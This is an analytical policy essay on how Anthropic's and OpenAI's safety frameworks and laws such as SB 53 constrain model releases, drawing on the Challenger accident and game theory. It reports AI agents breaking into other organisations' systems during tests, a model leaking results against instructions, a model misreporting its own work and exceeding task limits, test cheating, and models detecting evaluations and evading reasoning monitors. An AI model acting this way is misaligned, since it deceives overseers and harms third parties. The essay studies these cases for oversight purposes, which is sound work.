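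Anthropic's recent amendments all received approval. Under the current procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two officers also decide on releases. Anthropic can publish the new version as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand.

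Anthropic gave a respectable reason for every change to its rules. Published reasons are useful because other people can challenge them, but a company can usually find a respectable reason for a convenient change.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to satisfy with good drafting alone. A company could promise to apply looser rules only to models it has not yet begun to test, and to apply stricter rules immediately. Version 3.4 contains no such promise. If Anthropic had been bound by one, it would have had to either meet the old security standard for Claude Opus 4 or announce an exception and explain why it thought the risk from insiders was small. An exception would have given readers the same argument to consider, along with a record that the model did not meet the standard.

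Developers might object that they always have some model in testing, so a bad rule would stay in force for months. An announced exception solves most of this problem. Anthropic reported its own shortfalls in 2024 without serious harm, though the shortfalls were minor.

None of this would catch a company that sees trouble coming and changes its rules a year ahead. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before it had, by its own account, any model that would have triggered it. Catching such a change requires a test of its content. Anthropic has written one for its roadmap, saying it will try not to make goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Karnofsky's account suggests that being unable to achieve the old goals was part of the reason for version 3.0, since he considered them far out of reach. His other reason was that a pause by Anthropic alone would not have made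 the world safer. If that is wrong, the company gave up its most important safety commitment mainly because keeping it would have hurt the company too much.

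## Releases that were delayed, restricted or cancelled

Anthropic and OpenAI stretched or rewrote their rules, but between May 2025 and November 2026 they also delayed or restricted the release of several models, and OpenAI cancelled one. In two of the five cases below, the developer applied a published threshold. In the other three, executives described the decision as a choice or cited an unpublished standard.

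| Case | What the developer held back | Reason it gave | Cost it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Answers that could help build weapons | It had not ruled out that the model was over a threshold | Moderate extra computing |
| Mythos, February to June 2026 | Public access, for about four months | Unfinished cyber safeguards | Much of a lead of several months |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Some training, the launch and the most advanced cyber functions | The Critical cyber threshold | "Great cost and delays" to research |
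| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The whole model | Poor results in internal alignment tests | No figure |
| Anthropic's next model and some newer ones, November 2026 | The start of training, and general release | Safety work had to catch up | "Costly delays", without a figure |

### Claude Opus 4 and precautionary classification

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. These safeguards are meant to keep a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This approach is called precautionary classification: a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold until the developer can show that it has not.

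According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had to strengthen its safeguards if its models reached certain thresholds, "or if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had not determined this for Opus 4. It called the upgrade to ASL-3 a proactive decision that its policy allowed. Under the wording of the rule, though, its only alternative was to wait and test the model further.

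The safeguards included classifiers that blocked a narrow class of dangerous information and sometimes harmless questions. To protect the model weights from theft, Anthropic required two people to authorise access and began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives the company more time to notice a theft.

The rule probably did constrain Anthropic, though more in the months before launch than on launch day. Anthropic's full report says the company had started work on the safeguards in anticipation of future models. By May they were ready, and Anthropic had just lowered the security standard they had to meet, so the cautious classification was little burden. Anthropic could also hope that launching a model with stronger protections would improve its reputation. But reputation alone would not explain the earlier work across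 many departments, which Karnofsky credits to the policy.

Of the rules AI developers have applied, precautionary classification comes closest to a ban on relying on unverified assurances. If the developer in the earlier invented example had to treat its model as dangerous unless the chance of danger was below 5%, one passed test would not be enough, because it leaves the chance at 7.7%. Three passes out of three would lower it to 0.9%. The developer would therefore have a reason to gather more evidence and keep a full record of it.

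But nobody outside Anthropic has to check those three results. The company itself ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, for Opus 4. A critic objected in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company had not kept its earlier promise to define that level first, and a spokesperson replied that the promise came from an outdated version of the policy. Under precautionary classification, a developer cannot rely on a lack of evidence, but it can still rely on its own unverified tests.

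Developers also seem more willing to be cautious when they can put the required safeguards in place. The safeguards were ready for Opus 4, but the next level was probably years away for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic relied on partly subjective evidence to classify that model as below the threshold for automated research. OpenAI's uneven caution about GPT-5.3-Codex follows the same pattern. These are only a few cases, but they fit Karnofsky's account of how the consequences of a finding can affect judgement.

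### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI had a written basis for restricting Astra on 7 August 2026, even though it knew only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI must also start work on safeguards before any formal finding if a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

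If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it was still working on the update when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

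OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new security requirements. It continued smaller-scale training and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The company could argue that the new requirements were the missing standard, since the framework does not specify where or when to publish one, but it wrote them while Astra's release was pending. Anthropic had promised to define each safety level in advance to prevent this, but it abandoned that promise.

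OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the designation. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

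OpenAI then used its own tests to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI reached its conclusion while a new round of red-teaming was still under way. It mentioned external red-teaming but gave no results from outsiders.

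If unverified evidence could delay a release but not support one, the first set of results would have counted and the second would not. Astra would then not have been released until someone else had checked the safeguards. OpenAI's framework instead let its executives decide.

It is hard to separate the effect of the threshold from that of the attack on Hugging Face in July, to which OpenAI mainly attributed its two-week training pause. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the finding on 7 August led the company to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It already required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) The added requirement is the clearest sign that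 the threshold had an effect of its own, although a company without a framework might have reacted to the test results in the same way.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also mistakenly slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

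OpenAI's three posts about Astra in August and September don't give the original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. The company also had reasons besides its framework to be careful. Another attack on an outside company would have badly damaged its reputation and invited government action. Calling the model Critical also advertised how capable it was.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

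On 28 September OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

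Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness" when the model runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which made it more useful but probably also more likely to exceed its instructions.

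OpenAI has not published the bar, so outsiders cannot check whether the model missed it or earlier models met it. The Preparedness Framework could have provided one. If GPT-6.1 Astra was also at the Critical level, OpenAI needed safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model, and it is harder to argue that such safeguards are sufficient when the model ignores the limits of its task. But Jain did not mention the framework or a Critical finding in the statement to CBS News.

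Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects independent researchers' views on OpenAI's decision to withhold a model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but thought such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

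OpenAI was also under pressure from several governments. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a week after OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* adds that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to forbid new OpenAI models without additional safeguards. OpenAI also apologised to Australia that week because its models had accessed government websites without authorisation.

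OpenAI also had commercial reasons. It already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so customers missed only an improvement. An agent that misreports its own work is also a poor product, even if it never does anything dangerous. The company told the *Journal* that it would focus on making future, more capable models safer.

OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before its annual developer conference, which was awkward timing because the conference was an obvious occasion to promote a new model (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weak evidence that a written rule can, because the company has not identified a rule that the model would have broken.

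### Anthropic's delays to Mythos and its next model

Anthropic held back a model for longer than OpenAI did, apparently without a rule that required it. In October 2026, Dario Amodei was defending the company against Nathan Calvin's list of complaints. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that he disclosed Anthropic had finished training a Mythos-class model by February. Only a few partners could use it, to strengthen their cyber defences, until the safeguards for a public version were ready in June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the four-month delay as part of Amodei's defence.

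Anthropic kept its best model from the public in the months after it dropped its general pledge to pause. Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), described such decisions as in line with the company's mission.

The essay, published on 30 November, announced another delay. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, although several headlines presented this as a postponed release, including that of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that the company had separately postponed the general release of some other models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Anthropic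 was also moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei denied that a particular safety or security problem had caused the delay. He called the company's measures voluntary and reserved the right to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic therefore decides both when its safety and security progress is good enough and when training starts.

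Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before it went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The blogger suspects that Anthropic slowed work that outsiders could not see while launching its money-making products on schedule.

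The same post contains evidence in Anthropic's favour. In a stock-market filing of 26 October, the company had already told investors that it had recently delayed the training of a new model by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to its business. The blogger believes the delay was real because a false statement in the filing could have led to legal trouble. If this is the delay Amodei announced, Anthropic decided on it at least two weeks before declaring its automated-research threshold met, so the declaration did not trigger the delay, although executives may have expected the declaration.

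The financial cost to Anthropic is unknown. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. A delay can also protect a company's revenue if it prevents an expensive incident.

### Models that cause harm before release

A release gate only affects models that a company is trying to release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI's agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and on a more capable unreleased model.

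A strict gate could add to this danger, because developers must test models for hacking skills before they can show that a release is safe. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack, which would mean that its customers were using models under stronger controls than its testers were.

OpenAI's rules covered some internal work, but with gaps. The Preparedness Framework covers important agents that only employees use, and OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to internal models "in some cases". OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the rules on Critical models did not apply. The High-level safeguards against misalignment apply only to "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. Before July, OpenAI also did not monitor every test and training run in which models used tools.

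According to Transformer, OpenAI took an internal model offline after the model posted its test results on the internet despite instructions to keep them private. No law required the withdrawal, which slowed the company's own research. OpenAI later improved the safeguards and let employees use the model again. It did not tell the public about the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened.

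After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September, it again paused training of its most powerful models after a model that was supposed to be offline got answers from an outside chatbot. The Korea Times reports that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

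In both cases OpenAI paused after an incident and set its own conditions for resuming. In August the company wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which suggests the framework had not been enough to deal with these risks. In September it promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI also proposed in September to require safety cases before training continues, so a developer would have to make its argument before an incident forced it to stop. *Safety cases for frontier AI* had already included training and fine-tuning among the steps a developer should be able to justify.

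The evidence would be hard to produce because a model can gain new abilities in the next stage of training. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on tests it failed does not necessarily solve the underlying problem. A developer would need to show that the improvement carried over to new situations.

The rule would also need someone with the power to reject a safety case. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a similar point that the tests large developers already run before release need not have any consequences. When OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, it announced that its new safety and security requirements were in place. If it had first written a safety case and approved it itself, it could have restarted the run on the same day.

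## Why written rules lose or keep their force inside organisations

An organisation's rules can lose their force without anyone deciding to abandon them. Sociologists have studied how this happened in a space agency, a military operation and a factory. AI developers face further pressures from competitors and from the difficulty of testing their models.

### Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked from one of its rocket boosters because the O-rings, rubber-like seals in a joint, had failed. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging these seals. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first overlooked the joint's faulty design, then left it unrepaired once they knew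 about it, and eventually accepted the danger as a normal part of flying.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she thought NASA's managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she gave up that theory in the 13th month, when she found that the supposed violations she had picked out complied with NASA's rules. In 1985, for instance, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters after severe seal damage, and a manager waived it before each subsequent flight until Challenger. The commission thought he had ignored the rule. But at NASA a launch constraint only required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review.

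Vaughan called what she found the normalisation of deviance. After a flight, engineers would discover damage to a seal and treat it as a sign of danger, then analyse it and classify it as an acceptable risk. The first time, they set a numerical limit, and once the next mission had succeeded, that limit became a precedent for flying with damaged seals again. Over the years they accepted more and more erosion. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the risk assessments.

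NASA's reviews did not interrupt the process. At the lowest of four review levels before each launch, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety inspectors were independent, but they visited infrequently and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers considered serious.

The safe returns were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000. Even if Feynman was right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster would return safely. The successes therefore favoured management's figure over his by a factor of less than 1.3. An AI developer also learns little from releasing a few models with known weaknesses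 and seeing no catastrophe.

### The burden of proof on the eve of the launch

In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Allan McDonald, a manager at Thiokol, recalls hearing the day before the launch that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, the company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any previous launch.

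NASA's managers challenged the recommendation not to launch Challenger, and the engineers did not have enough data to persuade them that the launch was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The engineers had convinced one decision-maker at Thiokol of the danger, but he reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management, according to the Online Ethics Center. Thiokol then recommended the launch.

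The burden of proof had been on those who wanted to launch, but that night the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. In her 1996 book on the accident, Vaughan argues that the burden shifted because Thiokol had departed from its usual position. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, rejects this, arguing that the burden always rests on those who propose to put lives at risk and that nobody can prove a launch is certain to fail. The engineers also could not have had data from earlier launches in such cold, because there had been none. NASA's managers held the warning to a standard of evidence that the assurances of safety did not meet either.

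Allinson also objects to Vaughan's conclusion that the disaster was a mistake and not misconduct. He points to evidence in her own book that senior officials had purposely weakened NASA's internal safety system. He adds that NASA chose Thiokol's booster although its design ranked lowest of the four submitted, and that nobody told the crew about the seals.

Vaughan and Allinson also disagree about the middle managers. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it in writing. Vaughan found that the middle managers had followed the reporting rules. Allinson does not accept this as an excuse, because he thinks people should break such rules in an emergency.

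Some of the dispute is about facts. Allinson writes that the engineers unanimously opposed the launch. Vaughan counts 15 working engineers in the teleconference, seven of whom opposed the launch, and says the commission called only those seven to testify. None of the participants who were sent her manuscript contested her conclusions, but Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most vigorously, complained that she made them "sound like puppets". The others had a reason to welcome her account, because nobody in it had behaved badly.

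Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years before the accident, when the records show engineers and managers agreeing, and Allinson's for the last night, when the managers had heard a specific warning and could have waited for warmer weather. An inspector who checked only whether NASA followed its procedures would have found little wrong in either period.

### Practical drift and mock rules

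At NASA, people discussed each exception and signed for it, but rules can also lose their force without any discussion. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, blamed "practical drift", the slow separation of local practice from written procedure.

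The operation's orders were written for units that coordinated closely, but on most days the helicopters and fighters had little to do with each other, so each unit adapted the orders to its own work. The helicopters routinely entered the no-fly zone before fighters had checked it, which the orders forbade. These changes caused no trouble until the units met, each assuming that the others were following the written orders.

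The same could happen in an AI company if the safety team assumes that engineers monitor every test, while the engineers monitor only the tests they consider risky. Snook's theory explains one accident in detail, but we can't use it to estimate how often drift is harmless or even improves on a bad rule.

Some rules have no force from the start. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), the sociologist Alvin Gouldner described a gypsum plant with a no-smoking rule that came from its insurance company. Managers did not enforce the rule and workers did not obey it, except when the insurer's inspector visited. Gouldner called such rules "mock". The plant's accident-prevention rules worked much better, because management and the union had both helped to shape them and thought they were useful.

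A mock rule is an extreme case of decoupling. A safety framework could become a mock rule if a company published it only to satisfy a government and neither its executives nor its engineers believed in it. Gouldner studied a single plant, but his observation suggests that outsiders could test for this by checking whether compliance improves shortly before an inspection and falls again afterwards.

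### The advantage of releasing first

Executives who believe in a rule may still break it if they expect a competitor to do so. Suppose two developers each have a finished model, and a shared rule requires them to wait a month while outsiders check the safety evidence. If both wait, each scores 0. If only one releases early, it gains 5 points from being first and its rival loses 5. Each unchecked release also lowers both scores by 2 on average, because an accident would hurt the company responsible and damage trust in the other.

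| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: 3 |
| **A releases early** | A: 3, B: −7 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A does better by releasing early, whether or not B waits. If B waits, A gets 3 instead of 0, and if B releases early, A gets −4 instead of −7. The same is true for B, so both release early and end up worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

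The rule would be stable if a developer lost 6 instead of 2 from its own unchecked release, because that is more than the 5 it gains by being first or loses by being second. Each developer would then wait even if the other did not.

In an intermediate case, a developer gains only 3 from being first, still loses 5 from being second, and loses 4 if it releases a model unchecked. Each developer then prefers to wait as long as it expects the other to wait. The rule can hold without penalties, but it collapses if either developer stops trusting the other to wait.

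Repetition can also stabilise the rule. Suppose the developers in the table play the game with every new model, and each waits until the other breaks the rule and then never waits again. Breaking the rule gains 3 once and costs 4 in every later round. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, it keeps to the rule when

3 ≤ 4*d* / (1 − *d*),

which means that *d* must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. If a breach stays secret for one extra round, the cheater collects the 3 twice, and *d* must be at least √(3/7), or about 0.65. A shared rule is therefore more stable when developers can detect breaches quickly. It is least stable when a developer believes that its next model will decide the race, since later rounds then count for little.

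Antitrust law may prevent real developers from agreeing on such a rule. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for guidance on whether an industry-wide slowdown would violate antitrust law.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written exceptions for competition into their rules, which shows that competitive pressure influences what they promise. How much it influences releases is less clear, because a company that wants to launch quickly can always blame its rivals. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, both without waiting for competitors to do the same. But Astra was a flawed product, so OpenAI may have been better off holding it back whatever its rivals did.

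### From months of testing to days

Competition can also reduce the time people have to follow a rule, even when the rule stays in place. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for the reasoning model o3.

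OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, another outside group, had more time than the anonymous testers. It had three weeks with o3 before the model's release, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1–2% of test cases, and warned that conventional tests could no longer reliably detect such risks.

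Suppose testers need two months on average to find a particular danger and are equally likely to find it on any day. They would have a 95% chance of finding it in six months but only an 11% chance in a week. If automation made them ten times as fast, their chance of finding it in a week would rise to 69%. OpenAI's reply has some merit, but automated tests help mostly with dangers that someone already knows to look for.

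The 2026 cases show no uniform trend. OpenAI judged its safeguards for Astra sufficient before a new round of red-teaming had finished, whereas Anthropic spent months on the safeguards for Mythos. The developer's willingness to wait still largely determines how much time a model gets before release.

### Models that recognise safety tests

More time does not help if the test itself is misleading. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment decisions to thresholds that they assess partly with such tests.

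OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes three ways to find out whether the company's models behave as intended: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. OpenAI acknowledged that its models get better at detecting tests with every generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models can detect a test from invented data, inconsistent responses from tools, or obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour. A newer model may identify a test as artificial when its predecessor did not, even if OpenAI built the test from real conversations.

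Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings they came across during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, even though their reasoning mentioned being tested much more often in test runs (57.0–83.7%, depending on the model) than in real cases (4.6–23.5%).

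The models' guesses about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task, which meant ignoring the warnings.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate and naming a wrong one lowered it. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real work, where the researchers could only roughly match the situations.

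A small experiment on an Anthropic model found a gap in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a test designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The result still fits OpenAI's finding, because the added line hinted at what the test was measuring.

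The problem extends beyond these two models. Anthropic's internal audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had recognised a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) describes similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

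Researchers may also be missing cases in which models recognise that they are being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discusses OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Researchers often look for such signs in a model's reasoning, but in some tests the new model was also better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning.

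Executives cannot correct safety test results by subtracting a fixed amount, because the results are not always wrong in the same direction. The OpenAI models looked less safe in the test than in real use, while Fable 5.2 looked safer when told about the benchmark. Having an outside tester repeat the test does not solve this either, because the tester may get the same misleading result.

When tests are unreliable, executives facing a release gate that requires reliable evidence must either hold the model back until someone invents a better test or accept the best evidence available and call it sufficient. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic, where an unwelcome finding would have meant a long pause. If executives accept weak evidence once and nothing goes wrong, they have a precedent for the next model, as NASA's engineers did with the seals.

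Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems because there is no artificial test for the model to detect. However, this evidence exists only after someone starts using the model. A company could collect it from employees and a few partners before deciding on a public release, but this would expose those users to the risk first.

### What keeps rules in force

The evidence on what keeps rules in force comes mostly from single cases, and it is stronger for some conditions than for others.

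**Staff who helped write the rule** may be more willing to follow it. Gouldner's gypsum plant is the clearest example. Karnofsky's account of many departments working together on Anthropic's jailbreak safeguards suggests that people can also rally behind a demanding rule if they think they can meet it. But the ministry that runs China's police helped draft the rules on coerced confessions, and courts still rarely enforced them. The evidence that participation helps is therefore weak, and participation probably helps only if those involved want the rule to succeed.

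**Dated records of decisions** help outsiders discover what happened. Vaughan could trace the acceptance of seal damage over nearly a decade only because NASA had documented it and the commission had obtained the documents. In Chengdu, judges excluded more confessions in trials where prosecutors often had to play recordings of interrogations, though the defendants also had lawyers. This is fairly good evidence that records expose bypasses. The evidence that records prevent bypasses is poor, since NASA's managers signed a waiver before every flight. A record would be more useful if it showed the original limit next to each new one, so that reviewers could see how far the limit had moved.

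**A named person who can refuse** makes it harder for a group to drift into a decision. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay, so their objections could stop a flight. But on the night before the launch, McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation to launch, and a more senior manager signed it instead. One engineer later told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but was "not of that grade structure". These cases suggest that a right to refuse does little if a superior can override it or get someone else to sign. They are too few to show how often an officer with a real veto would use it.

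**Damaging incidents** are the best-supported reason that written rules gain force, at least in the short term. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training and extended its monitoring within weeks. Scandals over forced confessions led to reforms in both China and Taiwan. But the effect can fade. In 2003, 17 years after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, NASA lost Columbia and its crew of seven because a piece of insulating foam had damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it. The accident investigation board found strong parallels with Challenger.

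**Repeated dealings with an outside reviewer** should help in theory, because a developer that hides a problem today risks the reviewer's distrust at the next release. Prosecutors in Washington, D.C., dropped weak cases because they expected judges to suppress the evidence. But some judges were reluctant to call police officers liars when they saw them regularly in court, so familiarity can also make a reviewer lenient. NASA's outside inspectors had repeated contact with the agency, but they depended on its engineers to tell them what was serious. The evidence is mixed, and repeated reviews are more likely to help if the reviewer can choose what to examine and can return without the developer's goodwill.

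## Laws, regulators and penalties

A developer cannot drop a regulator the way it can stop working with an outside reviewer it finds troublesome. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027.

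### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to the "large frontier developers" among them, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

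A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including safeguards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third parties and the risks of internal use. The law itself sets no thresholds and names no tests, so a developer that writes a stricter framework must meet stricter requirements.

The developer must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the day it deploys the model. A system card is enough if it covers the required points. Had this rule applied in 2025, it would have prohibited the delays of three to six weeks in publishing reports on Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, if the developers and models were large enough to be covered. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day, a month after the law took effect. The deadline may have prompted this,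 but companies had published some cards on time before the law.

"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, so a limited preview for a few partners generally counts. Making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A company that calls a public release "experimental" might try to rely on this exception, but it would be hard to argue that millions of people are mainly evaluating a model. Developers also describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so a dispute like the one over Gemini 3 Deep Think could happen again.

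A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and the text appears to let the change take effect before publication. A company could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model the next day that the old rule would have stopped, and publish its reasons on 31 March. The transparency report would still have to summarise the steps the company took under its framework, so a careful reader might notice the change earlier.

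SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, an executive who reasonably trusts a mistaken test report is protected. The exemption covers only statements, so it is not a defence for breaking the framework.

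*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, bases the fine on the severity of the violation and caps it at $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

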